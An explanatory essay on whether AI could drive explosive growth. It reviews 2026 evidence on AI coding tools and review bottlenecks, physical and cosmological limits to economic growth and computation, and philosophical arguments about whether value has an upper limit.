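People who expect a large acceleration know about these obstacles. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines the months training takes and the cost of experiments, and argues that possible workarounds could still allow runaway progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves the computing used for experiments out of its model, so its conditions for an explosion don't settle this dispute.

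Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, gives about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, ten years of progress would multiply it by ten billion, and Forethought thinks software still has room to improve by that much. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

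In practice the supply of chips is growing quickly, and better AI earns money to buy more of them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is a second feedback loop, slower than the one through software. Political opposition could weaken this loop. They report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### What happened to software in 2026

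Programming is the best place to look for bottlenecks, because AI has changed it more than almost any other work and companies record nearly every step. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, as they adopted successive kinds of AI tools. The number of changes they saved to their code rose by 40% with tools that complete lines, by 140% when they added agents that work alongside the programmer, and by 180% with agents that work on their own.

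The increase in software that reached users was much smaller. Demirer and colleagues found that while saved changes rose by 180%, the number of projects rose by 50% and releases, the finished versions that developers publish, by 30%. They also found moderately more new apps in four large app stores, but no increase in total use. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, even lower than Jones and Tonetti assume.

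The formula gives a rough estimate of how far faster coding alone could raise output. If *A* rises to 2.8, output rises to 1.3 and σ is 0.25, then *a* is about 0.57 and the ceiling is about 1.33. So if the rest of software development stayed the same, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 33%, barely more than the 30% already achieved. To raise releases much further, developers would have to speed up the other steps, such as deciding what to build and testing it.

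One company's experience shows how that might happen. In June 2025, the technology chief of a medium-sized software firm told engineers to use AI to double the pull requests they completed each month. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before accepting it.) *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

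The company came close to its target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and doubled only after about nine months of use. The extra changes were larger than earlier ones, and longer working time explains at most a fifth of the increase. But each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to handle. Within months of the company setting the new target, software was reviewing more pull requests than people were, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment.

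Human review was becoming a bottleneck, and the company let AI do more of it. In the formula's terms, AI began to supply part of *B*. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo or fix, though some software faults take years to appear. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limits on how much its developers could use the AI tools.

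Other measures show smaller effects. The data page for *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised code contributions by only 3.6%. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine tenths reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

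Even the effect on individual programmers has become hard to measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that experienced developers took about 20% longer to complete tasks with the AI tools of early 2025. It began a new trial in August 2025 but now considers the data unreliable, because many more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI (METR, 2026). Those who refuse may well be the ones AI helps most, so the trial probably understates the benefit.

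### Lasting limits or slow adoption

Gains this small could mean that AI has met a lasting bottleneck or that people are still learning to use it. Results from He and colleagues partly support the second explanation, since developers kept improving for months after they started using AI. The gains were mostly in newer code, with almost none in the oldest. He and colleagues also note that the large computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only where firms reorganised their work and trained their staff. An executive's report about the past three years also covers a long period when AI tools were much weaker than they are now.

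Slow adoption is a less convincing explanation for the app stores, where total use did not rise even though a new app takes seconds to install. People have only so many hours to spend on their phones, so a new app may mostly take time from an old one. This limit could last, but it restricts the time people spend on apps, not the value they get from them. If a better app does in one minute what used to take ten, its users are better off even though total use falls.

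A longer record would help distinguish the two explanations. If adoption is the main problem, releases should catch up with coding as developers gain experience, even if the tools stop improving. If human effort is the bottleneck, releases should stay near their present level until AI takes over more of the other steps.

Some bottlenecks exist because people want them. A firm that sells customer-support software can start letting AI approve changes within months, because most mistakes are easy to fix. An aircraft manufacturer or a hospital has good reasons to keep a person in charge of each decision, and the law often requires it. Better AI would not remove such a bottleneck until people trusted it enough to change the rules.

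## How large an economy a finite universe allows

Even if machines could do every task, the economy would still need matter and energy. Several writers have worked out how long growth could continue at roughly today's rates before it needed more matter and energy than the universe can supply. Their answers range from a few centuries to about ten thousand years. These periods are short compared with the age of our species, but we can infer little from them alone about the next hundred years.

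### More economies than atoms

An economy that grows 2% a year doubles every 35 years. After 8,200 years it is 1.02^8,200 times its original size, or about 3 × 10⁷⁰. Holden Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, compares this with the number of atoms in our galaxy, about 10⁷⁰. Each atom would have to support about three economies the size of today's world economy.

The count of atoms is too high because it treats the galaxy's entire mass as hydrogen, although most of that mass is dark matter, which isn't made of atoms. Leaving out dark matter cuts the count to about 10⁶⁸, but makes the date only about two centuries earlier. The argument also assumes people could use the whole galaxy within 8,200 years, although light takes about 100,000 years to cross it.

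The economist Robin Hanson had made the same argument earlier, in *Limits To Growth* (2009). He assumed that the world economy doubles every fifteen years, which would multiply it by about 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years. Each atom within a million light years would then have to support 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living, or one person 10¹⁴⁰ times as well off. Slower growth only delays the problem, since an economy that doubled once a century would still grow by a factor of about 10³⁰¹⁰ in a million years.

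### Growth at the speed of light

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, consider the next 100,000 years, roughly the time it would take to settle the galaxy. Growth of 2% a year for that long would multiply output by 10⁸⁶⁰. The matter available to produce it would grow far more slowly:

1. Nothing travels faster than light, so after *t* years settlers can have gone at most *t* light years from Earth.
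2. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. If matter is spread evenly, the amount within reach therefore grows at most with *t*³.
3. The percentage growth rate of *t*³ is 3/*t*. That is 2% a year after 150 years, 0.2% after 1,500 years and 0.003% after 100,000 years.

Growth at any fixed percentage eventually overtakes *t*³. Sandberg and Manheim say it follows inescapably that long-run economic growth is at most polynomial, meaning no faster than some fixed power of time. But the cube law limits only the amount of matter, so the conclusion also requires a limit on the value each kilogram can yield. They defend that limit separately, in their discussion of value in general.

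Sandberg and Manheim also calculate the return on investing everything humanity will ever earn. World output is about $100 trillion a year. An income that continues forever is worth the yearly amount divided by the interest rate, so at 2% this one is worth $5 quadrillion. They give $50 quadrillion, apparently by mistake. The table shows the returns from both figures if people convert the galaxy's entire mass into something valuable. All rows but the last allow 100,000 years.

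| What the galaxy becomes | Yearly return on $50 quadrillion | On $5 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, at about its 2007 price | 0.075% | 0.077% |
| People who each produce $1 million a year | 0.080% | 0.083% |
| People who each produce today's world output every year | 0.099% | 0.101% |
| People who each produce 10¹⁰⁰ dollars a year | 0.297% | 0.300% |
| The same people, but in 60,000 years | 0.495% | 0.499% |

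The mistake hardly matters, because a factor of ten spread over 100,000 years changes the yearly rate by only about 0.002 percentage points. (For the last row Sandberg and Manheim give 0.51%, slightly more than their inputs produce.)

These rates are averages over a very long time, so even a low rate produces enormous total growth. In the second row, the investment grows by a factor of 8 × 10³⁵. Growth could be very fast for a few centuries and almost zero for the remaining 99,000 years, and the average would still be under 0.1%.

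The low averages matter for weighing costs today against benefits in the distant future. Economists often count a future benefit for less because money invested now would grow in the meantime. But at 2% a year, a dollar would grow to 10⁸⁶⁰ dollars over 100,000 years, more than the resources of any galaxy could provide. Sandberg and Manheim therefore favour very low discount rates over such periods, at least where the reason for discounting is that people could invest the money instead.

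### Whether growth needs more matter

The main objection is that people can get more value from the same atoms, as when a better novel uses no more paper than a worse one. Hanson's post quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's version of this objection, "Economics is about value, not matter". Caplan expected convincing virtual reality within a century and asked why everyone couldn't then preside over a simulated utopia that kept improving for ever.

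Hanson replied by asking what people would risk for such a life. Suppose the benefit of an income rises with its square root, so that a hundred times the income brings ten times the benefit. Someone living at subsistence level can either move up to today's average income, about twenty times as much, or gamble on an income 10¹⁴⁰ times as large, which they get only if 69 ten-sided dice all come up 1.

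Under the square-root rule, they should gamble. If subsistence has a benefit of 1, winning has a benefit of 10⁷⁰. A one-in-10⁶⁹ chance of winning therefore adds about 10, while the certain offer adds about 3.5. Hanson thinks no experience could be good enough for a human to take the gamble. Caplan answered that someone whose every thought came true in a virtual world might be infinitely better off than we are. Hanson asked whether that person would really give up half their income for an arbitrarily small chance of living that way.

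The reply depends on human psychology. Hanson limits his claim in *The Age of Em* to minds with psychologies like ours, in a passage quoted in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*. In his reply to Caplan, he allows that someone might design creatures with other values.

To be as generous as possible to the objection, Karnofsky supposes that the best second of a life is worth a full year of today's world output, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person who enjoys a year of such seconds. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds (his post says 3 × 10⁸), so this galaxy would be worth 3 × 10⁷⁷ times today's output. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach that size in about 9,000 years. After another 1,200 years of that growth, each of those people would need a year some 20 billion times better still.

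Karnofsky says this doesn't prove such growth is impossible. But he thinks anyone who learned to arrange matter so well would probably come close to the maximum quickly, rather than improve by 2% a year for thousands of years.

Both replies are about how much people would value the result if they compared it directly with life today. Official growth figures don't require that comparison, because statisticians usually compare years that are close together and multiply the changes. A long series of small improvements could therefore compound into a growth factor that nobody would accept as a measure of how much better life had become. Karnofsky sets this possibility aside by stipulating that he means growth in whatever makes today's output valuable.

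In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Tom Murphy makes an argument that also applies to money. He supposes that the use of physical resources stops growing when half the economy still depends on them, while total output keeps growing tenfold each century. Physical goods would then make up 5% of the economy after one century and 0.5% after two. Food and energy would cost almost nothing, even though everyone needed them and nobody could increase the supply. One person could afford to buy them all and then raise the price.

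Murphy concludes that the price of necessities would stop falling relative to everything else, and that growth in the rest of the economy would then end too. For example, if physical goods never fell below a quarter of the economy, total output could at most double after physical growth stopped.

Greater efficiency would help for a while. In an earlier essay, *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), Murphy explains that a power station operating between 1,500 kelvin and room temperature can turn at most 80% of its heat into useful work, while existing fuel-burning and nuclear stations convert 30–40%. He expects the economy to roughly double what it gets from each unit of energy before it reaches physical and engineering limits. At the present rate of improvement, about 1% a year, that would take around seventy years.

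This is the bottleneck argument with physical resources as the input that can't grow, so it also depends on how easily other inputs can replace them. Murphy admits that the claim about the economy follows less directly from physics than the claim about energy does.

Murphy also argues that food production could not shrink to 1% of the economy without leaving farmers far poorer than everyone else. But American farming has already shrunk to about that share, and farmers' incomes could keep up because far fewer people now farm. Food supply was growing as this happened, so the example doesn't refute Murphy's case of a fixed supply, but it does show that a necessity can become a very small part of what people spend.

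### What the reachable universe could compute

Over millions of years, settlers could go beyond our galaxy, but most of the universe would remain out of reach because the space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an increasing rate. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a signal leaving Earth today, even at the speed of light, could never reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light years away.

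We can see regions that are now much further away than that, up to 46.4 billion light years, because their light set out when they were much closer. The reachable universe has only (16.5/46.4)³, or 4.5%, of the volume we can observe, but it still holds roughly 20 billion galaxies. In about 150 billion years, even the nearest galaxies outside our own small group will be too far away to reach.

The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) explains that this boundary exists only if the expansion keeps accelerating. Ord says the standard model of cosmology predicts that it will, but that some evidence casts doubt on the model. If the acceleration stopped, settlers could keep reaching new galaxies forever, but the speed of light would still prevent their supply of matter from growing faster than the cube of time.

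*Computational capacity of the universe* (Lloyd, 2002) estimates how much computation the universe could have done so far. Lloyd applies the speed limit he had used for a one-kilogram computer to all the matter from which light could have reached us since the Big Bang. The matter's energy limits the number of operations per second, and multiplying that limit by the age of the universe gives about 10¹²⁰ operations. The matter could store about 10⁹⁰ bits, or 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information too. By Lloyd's deliberately high estimate, all the computers built by then had performed about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

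Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), calculate how much computing a civilisation could still do in the future:

1. Machines spread out from home at almost the speed of light, turn all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it back.
2. Radiation can get home only from the nearer half of the distance to the horizon, which contains an eighth of the volume.
3. Expansion stretches the radiation on its way, leaving it with an eighth of its energy on average. The civilisation therefore collects 1/64 of the energy within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.
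4. Accelerating expansion also fills space with extremely faint radiation, at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and cooling a computer below that temperature would take more energy. At the Landauer limit for that temperature, the collected energy could erase 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits.

This total and Lloyd's are so close partly because both depend on the same constants of nature and on either the age of the universe or its rate of expansion, which is roughly one divided by the age.

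The limit applies to energy collected in one place. Under the same assumptions, distant settlements that never sent anything home could together use up to 64 times as much. The limit is also on erased bits, and reversible computers need not erase any. Krauss and Starkman's earlier paper, *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (1999), described computing that gives off almost no heat as the only remaining hope for an endless series of computations on a finite amount of energy.

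Even then, memory would be finite. Scott Aaronson's thesis, *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World*, cites Raphael Bousso's argument that accelerating expansion limits any one experiment to about 10¹²² bits. A computer with that much memory could be in 2^(10¹²²) different states, and after passing through all of them it could only return to earlier ones.

Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law, defined as a doubling of computing power every eighteen months to two years, can't continue for more than 600 years. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) reports that Krauss later put the limit at under 400 years. The date depends on the starting point and the growth rate. Starting from Lloyd's estimate for human-made computers, a total that doubled every two years would reach 10¹²⁰ in about 590 years. If it grew 2.5 times a year, the current growth rate of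 the computing power of AI chips sold, it would take a little over 220 years.

### How soon growth could reach the limits

Limits to growth are easiest to date for energy, because we know how much people use and how much the Sun gives out. Murphy notes that energy use has typically grown 2–3% a year over the past century. He extrapolates at 2.3%, or a factor of ten per century, to show that such growth can't last. The table starts from today's energy use of 2 × 10¹³ watts and also shows growth at 30% a year, about ten times the world economy's current growth rate.

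| Limit | Power in watts | Multiple of today's use | Years at 2.3% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat that warms the Earth by 1°C | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 30 | 150 | 13 |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 8,700 | 400 | 35 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1,345 | 117 |
| A hundred billion stars like the Sun | 3.8 × 10³⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 2,460 | 213 |

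Growth could not keep to the schedule in the last row, because those stars are spread across the galaxy and even light would need tens of thousands of years to reach them all. Murphy calculates that at 2.3% growth, waste heat alone would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in a little over 400 years.

Until people reach another star, the Sun's output is a hard limit on the energy they can use. Energy use could grow 30% a year for more than a century before reaching that limit, at 19 trillion times today's level. The economy could grow even further if it got more out of each joule. Growth would have to slow sharply soon afterwards, because even settlers travelling outwards at the speed of light would, after 150 years, be gaining only 2% more matter a year.

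We can't infer from the limits whether growth will ever be that fast. Center on Long-Term Risk describes a forecast by Hanson, based on earlier jumps in the growth rate, in which the world economy begins to double every week or two within about seventy years. Growth would then reach its limits within a century or two. Center on Long-Term Risk also suggests that growth may already have peaked, since the world economy grew about 6% a year in the mid-1960s and about 3.5% in the 2010s. Karnofsky says that within ten thousand years the economy must approach its limits, stagnate or collapse, and notes that today's growth rates are only a couple of centuries old.

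Of the limits in the table, only the Earth's heat is close enough to matter much this century. If energy use grew 30% a year, people would have about 13 years before they had to move much of it into space, switch to sources that add little heat, or accept a degree of extra warming. But by then they would be using thirty times as much energy as today, whereas energy use grew only about tenfold over the past hundred years.

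## Whether value itself has an upper limit

A limit on matter does not by itself limit value, and people who argue that value is limited may mean one of three things.

- **Achievable value is finite.** People can reach only so much matter and energy, so there is a best outcome they could bring about.
- **Value per unit of resources has a maximum.** A kilogram or a joule can support only so much happiness, or whatever else is good.
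- **Goodness levels off.** However many resources people add, the outcome can never be better than some fixed ceiling. This is the view called bounded value.

Suppose a flourishing solar system is worth 1, and people could build one around each of the roughly 10²² stars within reach. If value adds up across systems, the total is 10²². Both the total and the value of each system are finite, but a future confined to one star would still miss almost all of the possible value. A modest future can be nearly as good as a vast one only if value levels off as the future gets larger.

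### The argument from a finite universe

Besides their calculation about growth, Sandberg and Manheim give a general argument that achievable value is finite:

1. People can affect only the reachable universe, which is finite, and only for a finite time, because in the very distant future matter decays until nothing done now makes a difference.
2. A finite region with finite energy has a finite number of possible states. By Bekenstein's limit, the reachable universe can hold at most 8.3 × 10¹²¹ bits, so it has at most 2 to that power of states.
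3. Value is what guides choice. To call one state better than another is to say which to choose, and whoever compares them is a physical being with finite powers.
4. In any ranking of finitely many states, the best is a finite number of steps above the worst.

A ranking leaves out how much better one state is than another, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. If getting nothing is worth zero, someone who prefers a 1% chance of A to getting B for certain must value A at more than 100 times B. But if there are finitely many states and each has an ordinary number as its value, one of those values must be the largest.

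If value depends only on the physical state of the world, a finite number of possible states is enough to limit value, whether or not anyone can compare them. The premise about choice therefore matters less in that case. Sandberg and Manheim use it mainly against people who think value could exist apart from the physical world, arguing that such value could not be relevant to any decision.

### Whether physics or ranked goods bring infinity back

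Current physics may be wrong, as many successful theories have turned out to be. Sandberg and Manheim reply that new theories have tended to add limits. Relativity, for example, forbids motions that Newton's laws allow.

This makes infinite value less likely but doesn't rule it out. Manheim announced the paper in a forum post, *The Upper Limit of Value*, where one commenter put the chance that physics is wrong about finitude above 0.1%. Expected value is the sum of each possible value multiplied by its probability, so even a 0.1% chance of infinite value makes the expected value infinite. Other comments suggested that value might be infinite if people learn to create new universes, or if our universe is a simulation run in a world with looser physical laws.

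Manheim answered that physics would have to be wrong in very specific ways, and that it is hard to accept staking everything on that possibility while neglecting the large finite value we are nearly certain of. That is a reason not to always act on expected value, but the expected value is still infinite, and the paper concedes that any chance of error makes it so.

Another objection is that some goods are infinitely better than others, for example that no number of bananas could make up for a human life. Sandberg and Manheim reply that ordinary numbers can express such a ranking in a finite universe. Suppose any amount of A matters more than any amount of B, any amount of B matters more than any amount of C, and the universe has room for at most *M* of each. They give each C a value of 1, each B a value of *M* + 1 and each A a value of *M*² + 1.

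The value for A is too low. If *M* is 2, one A is worth 5 and one B is worth 3, so two Bs are worth more than an A. The most that *M* Bs and *M* Cs can be worth is *M*(*M* + 1) + *M*, or *M*² + 2*M*, so A must be worth at least one more than that, which is (*M* + 1)². Decimal numbers work the same way. With *M* = 9, the values are 100, 10 and 1, and the tens and units columns can add up to at most 99. The formula in the paper's January 2021 text would give A a value of 82 instead of 100, which is less than nine tens. Correcting the mistake doesn't change the paper's conclusion, because the total is still finite.

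The reply works less well when outcomes are uncertain. The galaxy's mass would make about 6 × 10⁴⁵ blueberries, so someone who ranks bananas above any number of blueberries could value a banana at 10⁴⁶ blueberries. But a one in 10⁴⁷ chance of a banana would then be worth only a tenth of a blueberry. If someone prefers any chance of a banana, however small, to a guaranteed blueberry, no finite value for the banana can represent that preference.

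Even an infinite value can be a maximum. *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* describes a patient who will die within weeks without surgery and may die during it. Giving a long and happy life infinite value would explain why the patient chooses surgery even when it will probably fail. But the patient may not prefer anything to a long and happy life, so its infinite value could also be the maximum.

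Goods can also be ranked without infinities if their value levels off, a possibility that Simon Knutsson considers in an introduction to such rankings. Suppose the total value of pleasant music approaches 10 as the amount of music grows, while the value of friendship can rise to 100. Enough friendship then outweighs any amount of music, however large the universe is.

### Tiny chances, distant regions and copies

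Sandberg and Manheim also need to rule out infinitely small probabilities, since someone who trades a certain good for a vanishing chance of a prize must value the prize enormously. They imagine Robert, who gives up a guaranteed dollar for a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of winning $100 billion. If he won and saw the money in his bank balance, a forged statement or a delusion would still be a far more likely explanation. Even evidence that favoured the win by 10⁵⁰ to 1 would leave him almost sure that he hadn't won. They find it absurd to choose something one could never believe had happened.

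The example proves less than Sandberg and Manheim suggest. Any particular sequence of 333 coin tosses has a probability below one in 10¹⁰⁰, yet people who watch the tosses believe what they saw. People also care about things they will never learn of, such as how their grandchildren's lives turn out. Sandberg and Manheim's general limit allows far smaller probabilities, down to about one in *e*^(10¹²³), based on the number of quantum states of the visible universe. Under that limit, tiny chances of enormous finite prizes can still dominate a decision.

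The universe may also be infinite beyond the part we can reach. If it already contains infinite happiness, adding a finite amount leaves the total infinite, so it seems nothing we do can make the world better. Sandberg and Manheim reply that a decision should depend only on the difference it makes. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson support this for many ways of adding up value in an infinite world. They argue that if we can affect only a finite part of the world, we can reason as if that part were all there is.

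*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) suggests another way to choose, called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose the world is almost certainly infinite, and infinitely good or infinitely bad whatever we do, but might be finite. An action that does more good in the finite case dominates one that does less, even though neither has a defined expected value.

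Some decision theories make distant regions matter again. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave a second box containing $1,000. People who take only the closed box base their choice on something it can't cause. If an infinite universe contains infinitely many exact copies of you, similar reasoning implies that when you choose to eat a sandwich, they all do, and the value of the choice is infinite. A commenter on Manheim's post accepts this argument. In *On infinite ethics*, Joe Carlsmith says that causing infinite effects would probably require new science, while the argument from copies can use mainstream science but requires a stranger decision theory.

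Sandberg and Manheim call the argument a bit perverse, because people defend these decision theories by saying they lead to better results. This is a weak reply, since someone can adopt a theory because it earns more money in Newcomb's problem and then accept its other implications. But the infinity may make little practical difference. If the copies multiply the value of every choice equally, the better sandwich is still the better choice.

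In a later comment on *The Upper Limit of Value*, one of its two authors said that infinite value depends on specific and improbable claims and has little or no effect on most decisions. This position is easier to defend than the claim that the paper answers every objection.

### How much good a kilogram could do

Even if achievable value is finite, we don't know how far present life falls short of the maximum. That depends partly on how much value a given amount of matter could produce at best. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a reason to expect this amount to be limited. If value depends on conscious experience, and experience depends on computation, then a limit on the computation that a kilogram or joule can support also limits the value it can produce.

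Some people report experiences that suggest this limit is far above ordinary life. The essay quotes Dostoevsky, who said that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the happiness he felt during epileptic attacks. Taken literally, this would make those seconds tens of millions of times better than average ones. He was probably exaggerating, but in one survey more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

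Other evidence suggests there is less room for experiences to improve. Perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasant feelings may do the same. In one of the essay's thought experiments, readers choose between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. If the best possible experience is more than a thousand times better, the gamble has the higher expected value, but most people would probably take the guarantee. That choice could reflect a dislike of risk, so a second version replaces the gamble with three certain days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral years. The ten very good years still seem at least as attractive.

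Human intuition may be a poor guide to whether value has an upper limit, because evolution did not shape people to be as happy as possible. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but can hardly gain as much that quickly. This may explain why terrible pain is easier to cause than equally strong joy. Minds designed differently might have joys as good as our worst pains are bad. The essay takes no position on whether the best uses of resources are over a thousand times better than most likely ones.

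A high limit of this sort makes an ordinary future look worse by comparison. If some arrangement of matter did a thousand times as much good as the same matter used for happy human lives, a galaxy full of happy people would contain only 0.1% of the good it could have.

### The case for a ceiling on goodness

Total utilitarians measure how good an outcome is by adding up everyone's wellbeing. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a bounded version:

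*V* = *f*(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ)

Here *v*₁ is the wellbeing of the first individual, and so on. The function *f* always rises but never passes a fixed maximum. The essay suggests tanh, which rises almost in a straight line near zero and then levels off towards 1.

The essay illustrates this with a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, on Earth or beyond, who are wonderfully happy and free, with no war and very little suffering. The table gives wellbeing in multiples of this utopia and uses tanh for the bounded view.

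| Future | Total wellbeing | Share of the best, if value adds up | Share of the best, if value levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a utopia | 0.1 | 10⁻²³ | 0.10 |
| One utopia | 1 | 10⁻²² | 0.76 |
| Three utopias | 3 | 3 × 10⁻²² | 0.995 |
| One around every reachable star | 10²² | 1 | 1 |

One argument for the bounded view, shown in the last column, is that it fits how people feel about gambles. Few people would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If value adds up without limit, the gamble has an expected value of 10¹⁹ utopias. On the bounded view, its expected value is 0.001, compared with 0.76 for the guaranteed utopia.

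This argument depends on what we mean by value. In "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill define value using gambles. A future is half as good as the best if it is exactly as good as a 50% chance of the best and a 50% chance of extinction. Under that definition, to judge that the gamble is worse is to make a judgement about value. But one could also say that ten utopias are ten times as good as one and that gambling with humanity's survival would still be wrong.

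The St Petersburg paradox is another argument for an upper limit on value. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, …), so the total is infinite. A person who maximises expected value should give up any finite amount to play, although half the time they would win only 2.

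Assuming that an extra dollar is worth less to people who already have a lot of money solves the problem only for some prizes. If value rises with the logarithm of money, the original St. Petersburg game has a modest expected value, but changing the prizes to *e*², *e*⁴, *e*⁸ dollars and so on makes the expected value infinite again. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) reports that Karl Menger saw an upper limit on value as the only solution, since it keeps the expected value finite whatever the prizes are. Hardin, Jeffrey and Gustason also accepted a limit.

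Finite resources would make the expected value finite, but not small. If prizes are measured in common-sense utopias and capped at 10²², the game is worth about 74 certain utopias to someone who values each additional utopia equally. If value is measured with tanh instead, the game is worth only about 2.3.

Philosophers call a view fanatical if someone who holds it should give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. Even in a finite universe, choices can come very close to this, since a one in 10¹⁸ chance of filling all the reachable stars would still be worth 10,000 utopias. On the bounded view in the table, the chance of a prize must be above 76% for it to be worth more than one certain utopia. But that view also requires extreme caution near the upper limit. Someone with three certain utopias, worth 0.995, should refuse to trade them for a 99% chance of 10²² utopias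 and a 1% chance of nothing.

One can also avoid fanaticism without a ceiling on value by rejecting the rule of maximising expected value. Stochastic dominance, for example, does not by itself require anyone to give up a guaranteed utopia for the 0.1% gamble, because the utopia gives a better chance of reaching moderate levels of value.

Some defenders of a ceiling also appeal to the brain. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the argument that neurons can fire only so fast, so what a person gets out of a prize must stop rising at some point. The paper also reports Robert Martin's objection that any such limit would differ between people, and that some people seem to want money without limit. The argument also applies only to what one brain can experience. A second person has their own neurons, so it gives no reason to think that the value of a whole population levels off.

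People may also be bad at judging large numbers. The same paper mentions moral numbing, the tendency for people's reactions to stop growing as a death toll rises. If ten utopias feel hardly better than one for the same reason, the feeling is weak evidence about value.

### Where the ceiling would have to be

*Beyond Existential Risk* discusses upper limits on value because they bear on the claim, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that people who want to help the long-term future should concentrate on preventing existential catastrophe. That strategy would make sense if nearly every possible future were either almost worthless or almost as good as the best. An upper limit seems to support this division, since any civilisation that survived and prospered might come close to the limit.

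This works only if the ceiling lies in a fairly narrow range. If the ceiling is so high that only a trillion utopias would come near it, a single utopia is still almost worthless by comparison. If it is so low that the present world is already near it, there is little left to gain. A defender could answer that the ceiling falls within this range for a reason, because it is set by the judgement that a common-sense utopia is nearly as good as possible. But then the argument depends heavily on that one judgement.

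The essay's next objection is that a ceiling on the value of the whole universe makes distant lives relevant to what we should do. With tanh, one utopia adds 0.76 to an otherwise empty universe. If aliens have already built ten, ours adds about four billionths. How much we should sacrifice for future generations could therefore depend on how happy ancient societies were, or on life in galaxies we will never see, which seems absurd to many philosophers.

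According to the essay, if the universe contains a great many other beings, a bounded view leads in practice to much the same choices as one on which value adds up, though with more concern about losses. This is because we can change only a tiny fraction of the whole, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough stretch.

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) describes a similar effect for average utilitarianism, the view that the best population has the highest average wellbeing. If a million people have an average wellbeing of 5, adding one person at 7 raises the average by about two millionths, and adding two raises it by about four millionths. In a large enough world, average utilitarians should therefore add up how far each new person's wellbeing is above or below the existing average.

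With a ceiling, this happens for some curves but not for tanh, the essay's example. The table shows how many times as much good two new utopias do as one, for tanh and for another bounded function, *x*/(1 + *x*). If value added up, the ratio would always be 2.

| Utopias that already exist elsewhere | Two new utopias compared with one, tanh | Two compared with one, *x*/(1 + *x*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.27 | 1.33 |
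| 10 | 1.14 | 1.85 |
| 1,000 | 1.14 | 1.998 |

The curve *x*/(1 + *x*) gets straighter as the existing total grows. With tanh, each further utopia closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the ceiling, so the second still adds only about a seventh as much as the first. Defenders of a ceiling can therefore avoid the objection by choosing a curve like tanh, but distant lives would still affect how much any good is worth.

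Another possible reply is to put the ceiling on the difference humanity makes and ignore what exists elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this can violate stochastic dominance. Suppose there is an even chance that aliens have built one utopia or none. A steady plan adds one utopia in either case. A risky plan adds 2.1 if the aliens have built none and nothing if they have built one. The risky plan is better for the universe as a whole, because it gives even chances of ending up with one utopia or 2.1, while the steady plan gives even chances of one or two. But if we apply tanh to humanity's contribution, the steady plan scores 0.76 and the risky plan averages 0.49.

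### Whether badness has a floor

A limit on how good an outcome can be seems more natural than a limit on how bad it can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a solar system full of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Someone can leave it as it is or use a technology that will either end it painlessly or make it ten times as large. If ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. (The essay says below 10%, which reverses the probabilities.) This threshold seems at least fairly plausible, which suggests that badness keeps increasing with the amount of suffering.

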